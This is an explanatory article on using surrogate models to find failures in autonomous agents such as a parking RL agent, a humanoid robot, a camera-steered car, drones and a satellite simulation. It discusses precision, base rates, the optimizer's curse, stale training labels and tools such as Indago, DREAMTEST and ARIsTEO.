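# Surrogate models in testing autonomous agents: confirming predicted failures in the real environment

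## What a surrogate predicts and what a real run shows

Surrogate-assisted testing is a way to find failures in autonomous agents, such as driving systems, drones and walking robots, when each test run takes too much time or money to repeat thousands of times. The tester builds a surrogate model, a fast, inexpensive model that predicts a test's outcome, and uses it to search a large pool of possible tests for those that look likely to fail. The tester then runs the agent on only those tests in the target environment, which is the simulator, test bed or physical setting whose outcomes the tester wants to know.

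Surrogates predict failures that don't happen and miss failures that do, often enough that a list of predicted failures cannot replace a list of actual ones. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), which covers driving, robot manipulation and four-legged robots, starts from the problem that surrogates that take few resources to run can find many failures, many of which never occur in the target system.

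### A parking task

In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) tested an agent that parks a car in a simulated car park with 20 slots. The agent is a neural network that learned to park by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward.

A scenario is one full set of starting conditions, which here are the goal slot, the car's position and heading, and the slots already occupied by parked cars. In one scenario the car starts in the middle of the car park, the goal is slot 20, and other cars stand in slots 3, 5, 6, 8 and 13. The rules exclude some combinations, such as those that put a parked car in the goal slot or start the agent's car too close to the parked ones. Without such rules, a tester could report failures that no driver could avoid. Biagiola and Tonella later checked whether the failures were avoidable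 by training the agent further on the scenarios it had failed, and it learned to solve them.

Once the scenario is set, the agent chooses throttle and steering at every step. The episode ends when the car is in the goal slot at the right angle, hits a parked car, or runs out of time. The oracle, the rule that decides from a completed run whether the agent failed, counts collisions and timeouts as failures.

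### Why testers want a surrogate

A competent agent rarely fails. The parking agent was trained until it had succeeded in all of its last 100 episodes, and when Biagiola and Tonella then ran it in 100 random scenarios, it failed in about one. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, used a training log for the same task in which 2.6% of episodes were marked as failures. When they re-ran most of the scenarios with the fully trained agent, 1.4% failed. At that rate, random testing needs about 70 runs for each failure.

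Whether 70 runs is a lot depends on the time and resources each run takes. In the detailed driving simulators used in *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), one scenario took from tens of seconds to several minutes. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) points out that some driving simulators have to run in real time, so part of this time is hard to cut. At a minute each, 70 runs take over an hour and yield one failure. Physical trials also need equipment and a person to watch it.

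A prediction is much faster than a real run. Xu and colleagues' surrogate took about a millisecond per scenario on a graphics processor, and an ensemble of ten such models ranked 3,000 candidates in about 30 seconds. Running all of them at 30 seconds each would take 25 hours.

### Kinds of surrogate

The word "surrogate" covers models with little in common beyond their low computing requirements. The useful way to tell them apart is by their inputs and outputs.

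The simplest surrogate is a pass/fail classifier. It takes the numbers that describe a scenario and outputs a score between 0 and 1, which *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), a follow-up to Biagiola and Tonella's work, describes as a predicted failure probability. For parking, the input is 24 numbers: one for the goal slot, one for the heading, two for the car's position, and 20 ones or zeros that mark which slots are occupied. The classifier learns from pairs of scenario and outcome, so its data doesn't include how a failure came about.

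A regressor predicts how close the agent came to failing. This helps when failures are so scarce that a classifier has hardly any examples, since a near miss also carries information. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, built one for a drone that has to fly around two box-shaped obstacles. Ten numbers go in, five for the size, position and rotation of each box, and the output is the predicted minimum clearance in metres. A clearance below 1.5 metres counts as critical. The typical prediction error (root mean squared error) was 0.50 metres on layouts like those in the training data and between 0.71 and 1.46 metres on three competition missions. An error of 1.46 metres is nearly as large as the threshold itself, so on that mission the model could not settle whether any single layout was critical. It was still useful for choosing layouts: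 about 42% of the simulation budget went to tests that proved critical, against about 10% for the random generator that had supplied the training data. (The two figures come from different flight missions, so the fourfold gain is approximate.)

A drawback of using a regressor is that someone has to define "close to failing". For a drone, clearance is an obvious choice. For parking, Biagiola and Tonella used episode length, reasoning that a long episode indicates a struggling agent, but found it no better a guide than a pass/fail label. A long episode may only mean that the goal slot was far away.

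A Gaussian process gives a prediction together with a measure of its own uncertainty. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, fitted one to simulated runs of a motion planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path. Scenario parameters go in, and the output is a predicted criticality, for example one based on time to collision, along with a variance. For a new scenario x*, the two outputs are

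μ(x*) = k*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

σ²(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ K⁻¹ k*

Here y lists the criticality values from the runs so far, K holds the similarities between those scenarios, k* holds their similarities to the new scenario x*, and k(x*, x*) is the variance before any data. The prediction μ is a weighted sum of past outcomes, with weights that depend on similarity. The variance σ² is small near scenarios already run and rises towards k(x*, x*) far from them. Together, μ and σ² distinguish a scenario that will probably fail from one unlike any tried so far, which a classifier's single score cannot do. This distinction matters most when every data point is a physical trial, so *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) requires its surrogates to give well-calibrated uncertainty from a small number of real runs.

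A world model is a learned model of how a situation changes from one step to the next. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on the step-by-step records in the training log, which a classifier does not use. Given a scenario, the model generates a set of imagined episodes. At each step it predicts the agent's next action, the chance that the episode ends there, and how likely that ending is to be a failure. An episode's score is the sum, over all steps, of the chance of ending at that step times the failure prediction at that step. For example, an episode with an even chance of ending at step 40, with a failure prediction of 0.9, or at step 60, with a failure prediction of 0.1, scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The final score is the average over the imagined episodes. The driver in the imagined car park is a copy of the real agent that the model learned by imitation, so the real agent takes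 no part in the prediction.

A simpler simulator can do the same job as a learned surrogate. Sorokin and colleagues paired detailed simulators with simple ones of lower fidelity, meaning that they reproduce the real system's sensing, dynamics and interactions less closely. The simple ones give the driving system the true positions of other road users, whereas the detailed ones may produce laser-scanner data for it to interpret. They can also replace full vehicle physics with a basic steering model. A simple simulator takes a scenario and produces a complete run with a verdict. Unlike a learned surrogate, it runs the driving software under test, but it may miss failures that start in perception or in the physics. The speedup is also modest, at 1.8 to 4 times faster than the detailed simulator. Sorokin and colleagues use the word "surrogate" only for learned models, but a simple simulator's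 verdict is also a prediction about a run in another environment.

### From training log to real run

Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, shows how a surrogate fits into a whole test procedure. It extends an idea from Uesato and colleagues, who in 2018 first trained a failure predictor on an agent's training history.

The agent's own training provides the surrogate's data without extra runs. While the agent learns to park, it plays thousands of episodes (8,789 in this case), and the log records the scenario and outcome of each. The earliest failures are not useful, because an untrained agent acts more or less at random and fails everywhere, so Biagiola and Tonella discarded the first half of the log when they fitted the parking classifier. Because the second half contains few failures, they weighted the training so that all the failures together counted as much as all the passes. They then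 considered the candidate classifiers that caught at least a tenth of the failures and picked the one whose failure predictions were most often right.

The next step is to search for scenarios with high scores. One method, hill climbing, starts from a random scenario or one that the agent failed during training. It makes small changes, discards any that break the validity rules, scores each new version with the classifier and keeps the one with the highest score. In the parking case, the search runs for five seconds. A refined version uses the classifier's gradient to find and change the input that most influences the score. Biagiola and Tonella describe how this could turn an old failure into a new one. If the agent once failed with a parked car right beside the goal slot but has since learned to handle that layout, it may fail there again when its own car faces the opposite way. They also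 tried a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of scenarios and recombines the best of them.

Each search returns one scenario without running the agent. The trained agent then drives in that scenario, and the oracle decides whether the run fails. With the best search setting, an average of 27 in 100 of these parking runs failed, which is far more than with random testing, but the agent still passed most of the chosen scenarios.

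### Counting right and wrong predictions

To describe a surrogate's errors, a tester sets a threshold, treats every scenario that scores above it as a predicted failure, and compares the predictions with real runs. Take 1,000 parking scenarios, and imagine that the agent has driven in all of them:

| | Agent fails | Agent passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts a failure | 4 | 13 (false positives) | 17 |
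| Surrogate predicts a pass | 20 (missed failures) | 963 | 983 |
| Total | 24 | 976 | 1,000 |

Precision, the share of predicted failures that are real, is 4 out of 17, or about 24%. Recall, the share of real failures that the surrogate flags, is 4 out of 24, or about 17%. The false-positive rate, the share of passing scenarios that the surrogate wrongly flags, is 13 out of 976, or about 1.3%. The base rate, the share of all scenarios that fail, is 24 out of 1,000, or 2.4%. If the scenarios are a random sample of those the agent will meet in use, the base rate is also an estimate of the agent's failure rate.

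The counts are invented, but the first two percentages come from Biagiola and Tonella, who measured a precision of 24% and a recall of 17% for their parking classifier on part of the log held out from training. Both figures are very low, but a tester who picked scenarios at random would have a precision equal to the base rate, 2.4%. Choosing scenarios with the classifier therefore makes each run about ten times as likely to find a failure.

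A false-positive rate of 1.3% sounds excellent, and yet three in four predicted failures are false. Passing scenarios outnumber failing ones by about 40 to 1, so a tiny share of them still swamps the real failures. With b for the base rate,

precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

If 240 of the 1,000 scenarios failed, the same recall and false-positive rate would give 40 correct flags and about 10 false ones, a precision of 80%. Precision would be higher only because failures were more common, with no improvement in the surrogate. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate.

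Raising the threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall, and testers disagree about which matters more. Biagiola and Tonella preferred precision because their classifier guides a search, and false alarms misdirect it. Sorokin and colleagues consider a missed failure worse. Their method accepts the result from the simulator that needs less compute wherever it predicts that the two simulators will agree, so a failure that doesn't appear there may never be checked in the other simulator. Both preferences seem right for their purposes.

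Filling in the top row of the table takes 17 runs, and filling in the bottom row takes 983. A tester who runs only the predicted failures learns the surrogate's precision but nothing about its recall.

### The score and the run

Suppose the search returns a parking scenario with a score of 0.95. That score is a reason to run the scenario before one that scored 0.40, but the chance of a crash may not be 95%. Xu and colleagues warn that their own scores need not match real frequencies, because they trained the world model on extra failures, so they use only the order of the scores. Indago's weighting skews the training in the same direction, so the same caution should apply to its scores.

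The difference between a prediction and a real run is easier to forget with a world model, since it produces an entire episode, which may end in a crash. In a driving task that Xu and colleagues also studied, the imagined car sometimes carried on past the point where the real one had crashed. The scores could still rank scenarios usefully, which is enough for the search. Xu and colleagues write that the simulator "remains the oracle that confirms each outcome".

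A run in the target environment records the throttle and steering the trained agent chose, the path the car took, and whether that path counts as a failure. The surrogate's score is a reason to run a scenario, but the run provides the evidence of whether the agent fails. If the car hits the vehicle in slot 19, the agent has failed even if the surrogate gave the scenario a score of 0.05, and a clean park is not a failure even if the score was 0.95.

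## Why many predicted failures do not happen

In Indago's most productive search on the parking task, the agent passed in 73% of the scenarios the search had picked as likely failures. Biagiola and Tonella also tested agents on two other tasks, where the results varied more. In Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot has to go 300 steps without falling. A scenario sets the 47 starting positions and velocities of its joints, each within 0.03 of a reference value. In Driving, a small simulated car steers by camera along a generated road and fails if it leaves the road. A scenario sets the shape of the road.

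For each task, Biagiola and Tonella ran the trained agent in all 100 scenarios that the search proposed. The table gives averages over ten repetitions for their two best settings, one using hill climbing and the other a genetic algorithm. Both started from failures in the training log and used the classifier's gradient to select what to change.

| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
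| Precision on held-out log data | 24% | 62% | 25% |
| Recall on held-out log data | 17% | 48% | 12% |
| Confirmed failures, hill climbing | 13 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 11 of 100 |
| Confirmed failures, genetic algorithm | 27 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 42 of 100 |
| Failures in random scenarios | 1 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

Even the weakest of these searches did about three times better than random testing, but in every case most of the proposed scenarios passed. The surrogate's precision on held-out data was a poor predictor of how many would fail. Humanoid, for example, had by far the highest precision but the fewest confirmed failures.

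In 2026, Xu and colleagues used the same three tasks with different training logs and the world model described earlier. Each method proposed 50 scenarios. Their best combinations of surrogate and search found 14.5 confirmed failures in Parking (29% of proposals), 21.5 in Humanoid (43%) and 12.2 in Driving (24%). The best competing surrogates found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8. These counts exclude failures that the search had copied from the log, so the share of proposals that failed can be somewhat higher. A better surrogate helped, but most of its proposals still weren't new failures.

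### How accurate the world model is

Each of the world model's imagined episodes, or rollouts, begins from a starting state with a random component, so that one scenario can lead to several different episodes. At every step, one network outputs d_t, the chance that the episode ends at step t, and another outputs y_t, the prediction that an ending at that step is a failure. To end at step t, an episode must first get through all the earlier steps, so the chance of ending there is

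w_t = d_t × (1 − d_1) × (1 − d_2) × … × (1 − d_(t−1))

w_t is the weight on y_t in the episode's score. The rollout stops when it reaches a time limit or when the chance that the episode is still going is tiny, and the last step receives the remaining probability.

The predictions are weighted by w_t because the failure network learned only from the final steps of logged episodes, so it has had little training for steps halfway through an episode. Xu and colleagues compared the weighted sum with using only the highest failure prediction in each episode. Their main measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores the base rate. In Parking, on the labels in the log, the weighted sum scored 0.156 and the highest prediction scored 0.039.

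Logged scenarios were then re-run with the final agent to get fresh labels. The world model scored 0.120 in Parking (base rate 1.4%), 0.198 in Humanoid (6.6%) and 0.422 in Driving (12.8%). A pass/fail classifier of Indago's type scored 0.061, 0.149 and 0.235, respectively. The world model was therefore between three and nine times better than chance, but far from perfect.

If one failing and one passing scenario are drawn at random, the world model gives the failing one the higher score about 80% of the time in all three tasks. Still, in a pool of 1,000 parking scenarios, where about 14 fail, a typical failing scenario has about 180 passing ones ranked above it.

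Accuracy drops further on scenarios unlike the training data. The 80% figure falls to 75% for the most winding roads, to 77 or 78% for robots that start with an unusual torso height, and to 63% for goal slots absent from the training data. The pass/fail classifier got 43% on those slots, which is worse than chance.

The imagined episodes are inaccurate. After 30 steps in Driving, the imagined path had an error of 0.55 in standardised units, compared with 0.60 for predicting the average path from the training data. The imagined episodes still contribute a lot in that task. When Xu and colleagues kept the trained model but scored scenarios without imagining the episode, the area under the curve fell from 0.393 to 0.177. In Humanoid, the area hardly changed, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot will fall.

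### Labels from an earlier agent

Both surrogates learn from the training log, which was recorded while the agent was still changing. A scenario that the agent failed halfway through training may be easy for the final agent. Xu and colleagues could measure the size of this effect because their new labels show what the final agent does in scenarios already labelled in the log.

| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
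|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios re-run | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Labels that changed | 91 (2.0%) | 845 (7.9%) | 518 (10.0%) |
| Recorded failures that now pass | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Recorded passes that now fail | 20 | 406 | 291 |

Changing 2% of the labels can affect a large share of the recorded failures because nearly all the labels are passes. The log's failure rate in Parking was 2.6%, so the 4,547 scenarios should include about 118 recorded failures. If 71 of those scenarios pass with the final agent, about 60% of the recorded failures are wrong for that agent. The same calculation gives about 59% in Humanoid and 38% in Driving. A surrogate that learned these labels perfectly would still be wrong about many of the failures it predicted.

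Not every changed label is stale, because the same agent can fail in one run and pass in the next. If only luck had varied, about as many scenarios would have switched from fail to pass as from pass to fail. That is roughly what happened in Humanoid, where 439 switched from fail to pass and 406 switched the other way, although an agent that had lost some skills and gained others could produce the same pattern. The Parking agent had mostly improved, since 71 scenarios switched from fail to pass and only 20 switched the other way, a difference that luck alone is unlikely to explain.

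Biagiola and Tonella also found that most recorded failures did not recur when they re-ran them with their own trained agents, after dropping the first 30% of the log. Only 31 in 100 failed again in Parking, 13 in Driving and 1 in Humanoid.

Dropping more of the early episodes from the log makes the remaining labels more recent but leaves fewer failures to learn from. Biagiola and Tonella chose the cut-off for each task by how well the resulting classifier did on held-out data. They dropped the first 50% of episodes for Parking, 30% for Driving and 10% for Humanoid. The held-out data came from the same log, with only the first 5% removed, so a classifier could score well by predicting the failures of an agent that was still in training.

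### Random actions during training

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try things it doesn't yet know to be good, so it adds some randomness to its actions during training. Suppose a self-driving car in training is passing close to a parked car, and a random turn of the steering wheel sends it into the other car's door. The log records the scenario as a failure, but the finished agent parks normally because it drives without the added randomness.

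Biagiola and Tonella say their classifier can only approximate the agent's real behaviour, partly because the agent takes random actions during training and partly because the log may be too small and too uniform to represent all the conditions the agent could meet. Neither they nor Xu and colleagues measured how many recorded failures came from random actions. In the relabelling table, these failures look the same as stale ones, because both change from fail to pass. To tell them apart, a tester could run the final agent twice on the same scenarios, once with the training randomness on and once with it off.

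Some of this damage may be avoidable. In a separate experiment, Biagiola and Tonella trained agents on easier versions of the tasks and compared the pass/fail classifier with a regressor. In Humanoid, the regressor learned from how near the robot's torso came to the height at which it counts as fallen. It led to 12 confirmed failures in 100, against 3 for the classifier. In Driving, the regressor learned from the car's distance from the middle of the road and led to 10, against 3 for the classifier. Biagiola and Tonella attribute the difference to the finer signal that a continuous measure gives the surrogate. A single random action may also distort a distance less than it distorts a pass/fail result, although the experiment did not test this.

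### Few failures to find

Perfect labels would still leave the problem of the low base rate. Take a surrogate that flags 50% of the failing scenarios and wrongly flags 5% of the passing ones. With the fresh base rate for Parking, 1.4%, Bayes' rule gives

precision = (0.50 × 0.014) / (0.50 × 0.014 + 0.05 × 0.986) = 0.0070 / 0.0563 ≈ 12%

If a surrogate with a 5% false-positive rate correctly flags 7 failures in a pool of 1,000 scenarios, it also wrongly flags about 49 scenarios. To raise precision to 50% without losing recall, it would have to cut its false-positive rate to 0.7%.

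The same calculation shows why a surrogate's precision on the training log can overstate its precision on the finished agent. The parking log had a failure rate of 2.6%, at which this surrogate would have a precision of 21%. The finished agent has a failure rate of 1.4%, which lowers the precision to 12% even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. As an agent improves, a growing share of its predicted failures will be false.

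The failure rate in the log may also differ from the rate among newly generated scenarios. When Xu and colleagues re-ran the logged roads with the final driving agent, it failed on 12.8% of them. At that rate, 50 random roads should contain about six failures, but their random testing found fewer than one on average, so a tester could not have inferred the failure rate for new roads from the log. Perhaps the logged roads were harder than new ones.

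Base rates describe what happens when a tester runs every scenario that scores above a threshold. A search instead looks for the highest scores, where real failures should be more common. This is how the genetic algorithm in Driving could reach 42% with a classifier whose held-out precision was 25%.

### How search selects overestimates

A surrogate scores some scenarios too high and others too low. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring scenarios collects dangerous scenarios as well as ones the surrogate has overestimated.

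*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general effect in decision-making: someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even when the estimates are unbiased. An online entry, *Optimizer's curse*, quotes their example of three options that are all worth exactly zero, where each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates overstates the option's value by 0.85 on average.

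With a large pool of scenarios, the effect is much bigger. Let each scenario have a true severity, meaning how badly the agent will do in it, and let the surrogate's score be

score = severity + error

Suppose that severity and error are independent, that each follows a standard normal distribution, and that a scenario's score is their sum. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the highest score among 1,000 candidates averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Because severity and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of a given score. The top scenario's true severity therefore averages about 2.3, and the other 2.3 is error.

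If the agent fails whenever severity is above 2.2, it fails in 1.4% of scenarios. The top candidate's score is about twice that threshold, but it fails only about 55% of the time. If the tester runs the 50 highest-scoring candidates, about 8 fail, a confirmation rate of 16%. The rate is this low even though the surrogate's errors average out to zero and the data contain no stale labels or random actions.

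Those 8 are more than half of the roughly 14 failures in the whole pool, whereas a random sample of 50 would contain fewer than one on average. The search is therefore still well worth doing, even though selection makes the scores misleading.

A longer search raises both the true severity of the top-scoring scenario and the surrogate's overestimate of it. With 100,000 candidates, the top score averages about 6.2 and the true severity about 3.1. These figures assume, as a simplification, that the surrogate's errors follow a normal distribution. If the surrogate is badly wrong about a few unusual scenarios, a longer search is also more likely to find them. A search guided by the classifier's gradient carries the same risk, because it changes the scenario in whatever way raises the score fastest, whether or not the agent would do any worse.

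The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) kept this finding in a correction to their paper, which replaced some of their simulated figures. A tester can therefore trust the top of the ranking more when a few scenarios are much worse than the rest.

One remedy is to shrink extreme estimates towards the average. In the example above, halving every score gives the expected severity. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a standard way to do this. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor makes the tester's expectations more realistic but does not change the ranking of the scenarios.

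Averaging several models can change how candidates rank. If ten surrogates made independent errors, averaging them would raise the true severity of the top-ranked candidate in the example from 2.3 to about 3.1. In Xu and colleagues' results, averaging ten world models instead of using one raised the number of new failures found by their best search from 10.2 to 14.5 in Parking, from 12.7 to 21.5 in Humanoid and from 7.7 to 12.2 in Driving. But all ten models learned from the same log, so averaging can't remove the errors they share, such as those caused by stale labels.

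Selection also makes it hard to judge a surrogate by its precision on held-out data, because that precision covers every scenario scored above the threshold, while the search uses only the very highest-scoring ones. For example, two bachelor's theses at Delft University of Technology used Indago's parking data and genetic algorithm but replaced the classifier. *XGBoost as a Surrogate Model for Testing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Ramai, 2025) used a model built from many small decision trees. *Surrogate Reloaded* (Montero González, 2025) used a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight.

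| | Held-out precision | Held-out recall | Confirmed failures of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indago's classifier | 10–11% | 42–48% | 14.98 |
| Decision trees (Ramai) | 44% | 53% | 17.66 |
| Bayesian network (Montero González) | 19% | 31% | 19.14 |

The decision trees had more than four times the precision of Indago's classifier but found only 18% more failures. The Bayesian network had less than half the precision of the decision trees and lower recall, but its search found the most failures. However, Montero González tried ten networks and chose this one for the number of failures it had found in earlier searches, which gave it an advantage, and the theses cover only one task. Still, they give good reason to doubt that the surrogate with the best held-out scores will lead to the most confirmed failures.

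The precision in the first row also varies between studies. Biagiola and Tonella had reported 24% for their parking classifier, while the two theses measured 10% and 11% on their own test sets, so any one of these figures is a rough estimate.

### Scores that are not probabilities

Both surrogates were trained with extra weight on failures, which makes their scores too high to be read as probabilities. Without that weight, a classifier could reach 97% accuracy by predicting a pass every time.

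If a share b of Indago's training scenarios are failures, its balanced weighting multiplies the predicted odds of failure by (1 − b)/b. Dividing by the same factor gives the real odds. With b at 2.6%, the factor is about 37. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, and dividing by 37 gives odds of about 0.5 to 1, a probability of 34%. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 2.6%, the same as for an average scenario in the log.

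Montero González counted any score above 0.5 as a predicted failure. For a classifier with balanced weights, that threshold flags every scenario that looks slightly riskier than average. This may be one reason Indago's classifier did so poorly in the theses.

The correction assumes that the classifier is otherwise accurate, and it does not address selection or stale labels. Xu and colleagues also found that when a world model predicts a car driving on past the point of the real crash, the car's failure score moves towards zero. Oversampling raises the scores and this error lowers them, so a tester can't be sure whether a given score is too high or too low.

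Inflated scores lead the tester to expect more failures than the real runs will produce. Unlike the other causes, they do not lead the search to worse scenarios, as long as the scenarios are still ranked in the same order.

### The gap in Humanoid

In Indago's results, the held-out precision and the confirmation rate differ most in Humanoid, where the classifier had a held-out precision of 62% but the searches confirmed 3 or 4 failures in 100. In Parking and Driving, some confirmation rates are above the held-out precision and others are below it, so there is less to explain.

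Different base rates of failure could explain much of the gap. The held-out data came from nearly all of training, including periods when the robot fell often, while the trained robot fell in only about 1 in 100 random scenarios. Biagiola and Tonella don't give the failure rate in the held-out data. If it was 10%, the drop to 1% would by itself cut the precision from 62% to about 13%.

That would still be three or four times the confirmation rate, and the labels are a likely cause of the remaining gap. When Biagiola and Tonella re-ran the recorded Humanoid failures, only 1 in 100 failed again, so even a classifier that reproduced the log perfectly would have flagged scenarios that the trained robot nearly always survives. The test for failure was also stricter after training. Each label in the log came from a single episode, but a proposed Humanoid scenario counted as a failure only if the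 robot fell in more than half of ten runs. A starting pose that makes the robot fall 30% of the time could easily be logged as a failure, but would almost certainly count as a pass in the final test.

Selection and random actions during training would both widen the gap further. Biagiola and Tonella did not run the experiments needed to separate these causes, so how much each contributed is unknown.

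Xu and colleagues also tried a pass/fail classifier with gradient-guided hill climbing on Humanoid. A single classifier led to 10.8 new failures in 50 proposals, or 22%, compared with Indago's 3%. However, their robot fell more often to begin with, in 6.6% of the logged scenarios they re-ran, and they counted a failure after a single run. They had also re-tuned the classifier on a larger log. These differences make the comparison inconclusive, but it does make it less likely that the method itself was the main problem.

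### Ranking and reporting

Arguably, these false predictions matter little, because a surrogate only has to put the scenarios in a useful order. Biagiola and Tonella argue that a search can work with imperfect guidance as long as it has a direction. Xu and colleagues make the same case for imagined episodes.

This argument is right about search. If every score were cut in half, the order would stay the same, so the tester would run the same scenarios. The results also support it, since surrogates with poor precision and badly inflated scores still found failures many times faster than random testing did.

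Even for search, a more accurate surrogate isn't always more useful. In Driving, Xu and colleagues found only 3.8 new failures in 50 proposals when their genetic algorithm used the averaged world models, and 6.7 when it used a less accurate surrogate. They attribute this to the accurate model keeping the search close to failures already in the log. When they used the same world models to rank 3,000 new roads, without the genetic algorithm, they found 12.2.

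Ranking cases correctly is not enough for reporting results. The number of predicted failures depends on the threshold and on how inflated the scores are, and both can change while the order stays the same. In Humanoid, the best search ranked 3,000 starting poses and selected the top 50. The robot fell from 21 or 22 of them. If a tester had reported all 50 as failures without running them, more than half of the predictions would have been wrong, and the tester could not have told from the scores which ones.

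## Choosing which scenarios get a real run

Suppose a tester has used a surrogate to score 3,000 candidate scenarios and has time for 50 real runs. If the tester runs the 50 with the highest scores, some may be near copies of each other, many may owe their high scores to the same surrogate error, and failures with low scores won't be run. Other ways of choosing the 50 avoid some of these problems. They differ in what the tester relies on the surrogate for and in which of its errors stay uncorrected.

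### Running the top scores at the end

Indago and DREAMTEST both search for scenarios before running the agent, so the tester relies on the surrogate only to rank scenarios. A real run confirms every reported failure, so false positives waste runs but never end up in the results. If the surrogate gives a failing scenario a low score, that scenario never gets a run and the failure is missed.

The real results also arrive too late to change the selection. If the parking surrogate overestimates the risk of failure in every layout with a car beside the goal slot, such layouts may fill most of the list. Five successful parking runs in a row would make the mistake fairly obvious, but by then the tester has already chosen the other 45 scenarios.

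In return, the runs can be done in parallel. Fifty runs of 30 seconds take 25 minutes on one machine and two and a half minutes on ten. The surrogate also stays the same throughout, so the confirmation rate applies to one model instead of a series of them. Wasting some runs matters little when they are this short, but when a run takes an hour or more, it makes sense to use each result to choose the next scenario.

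### Refitting the surrogate after each false positive

*Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) presents ARIsTEO, a tool for testing slow simulation models of machines and their control software. The main example is a satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate 24 hours of operation. One requirement is that the satellite's orientation stays within 2 degrees of its target. A scenario consists of a temperature curve for each of four components, such as the gyroscope, and each curve passes smoothly through 16 chosen values.

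The search needs a number that shows how close a run came to breaking the requirement. If error(t) is the angle between the actual and the target orientation at time t, a suitable number is

margin = the smallest value of 2 − error(t) over the 24 hours

A negative margin means that the satellite broke the requirement. ARIsTEO then works in rounds:

1. It runs the original model once and records the inputs and outputs at every time step.
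2. It fits a surrogate to that recording.
3. It searches the surrogate for a scenario with a negative margin. In the satellite tests, each search could try 100 scenarios.
4. It runs the scenario it has found on the original model.
5. If the original model also breaks the requirement, ARIsTEO returns the scenario as a confirmed failure and stops. If not, the predicted violation was spurious. ARIsTEO adds the new recording to its data, refits the surrogate and goes back to step 3, until it has used up its allowance of real runs.

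The surrogate is an equation that predicts the next output from recent inputs and outputs. With a single input u and a single output y, one of the simplest versions is

y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + a₂y(t−2) + … + b₁u(t−k) + b₂u(t−k−1) + … + e(t)

Here k is the delay before the input has an effect, e(t) is noise, and fitting means choosing the a's and b's that minimize the prediction errors. The tester picks the type of equation in advance, and ARIsTEO keeps that type when it refits. Menghi and colleagues tried 35 versions on smaller models and picked one that tended to find violations in few rounds, without checking which version predicted most accurately.

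A single 24-hour run is enough to fit the first surrogate, which has only a few coefficients, because the simulation records a value every 0.0312 seconds and so produces about 2.8 million time steps. But the run uses only one set of temperature curves, so the surrogate may be badly wrong about the others.

The loop is modelled on counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a method from formal verification, which tries to prove that systems meet their requirements. CEGAR searches a simplified model of the system for a violation, called a counterexample. If the real system could not behave that way, CEGAR adds detail to the simplified model and searches again. In CEGAR's usual form, the simplified model allows everything the real system can do and possibly more, so if it has no violations, the real system has none either. A fitted surrogate comes with no such guarantee, so the original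 model may still break the requirement when ARIsTEO finds nothing.

Menghi and colleagues compared ARIsTEO with S-TaLiRo, an open-source tool that applies the same kind of search directly to the original model. They used five small models that run quickly enough to repeat each test 100 times. Fitting and searching a surrogate made each round on the satellite model about 18% longer than a direct run, so they gave S-TaLiRo more runs to even out the time. On three of the models, ARIsTEO found a violation in 75% of attempts and S-TaLiRo in 35%. On the other two, both from smart-home systems, ARIsTEO found one in 6% of attempts and S-TaLiRo in 7%. Menghi and colleagues suggest that these two are harder to fit because they have more outputs and shorter simulations. The paper reports that ARIsTEO found 24% more violations, which is the average gap over all five models in percentage points.

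On the satellite model, ARIsTEO found violations of all three versions of the requirement in about four hours each. S-TaLiRo found none for the two stricter versions in the same time, but it had little chance, because four hours allow only two or three direct runs. ARIsTEO found all of its violations in the first round, before it had refitted the surrogate. The satellite results therefore support searching a surrogate fitted to a single run, but they don't show whether refitting helps. On the small models, success increased with the number of rounds. In one model of a car's transmission, for example, the success rate rose from 85% with five rounds to 100% with 13. However, each extra round is also another attempt to find a violation, and none of the experiments switched refitting off, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from refitting.

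With this rule, the tester uses the surrogate to predict one violation at a time. Each false positive uses up a real run, but the result improves the surrogate. The loop stops at the first confirmed failure, so it can show that a requirement can fail, but a tester who wants many different failures has to restart it.

### Adding the candidates with the most uncertain predictions

If a surrogate also estimates its own uncertainty, the tester has another reason to choose a scenario. For example, it might predict a clearance of 1.2 ± 0.1 metres for one drone layout and 2.5 ± 1.5 metres for another. If anything below 1.5 metres is critical, the first layout is very likely a failure. The second probably isn't, but running it would teach the tester more, because the surrogate has hardly any information about similar layouts.

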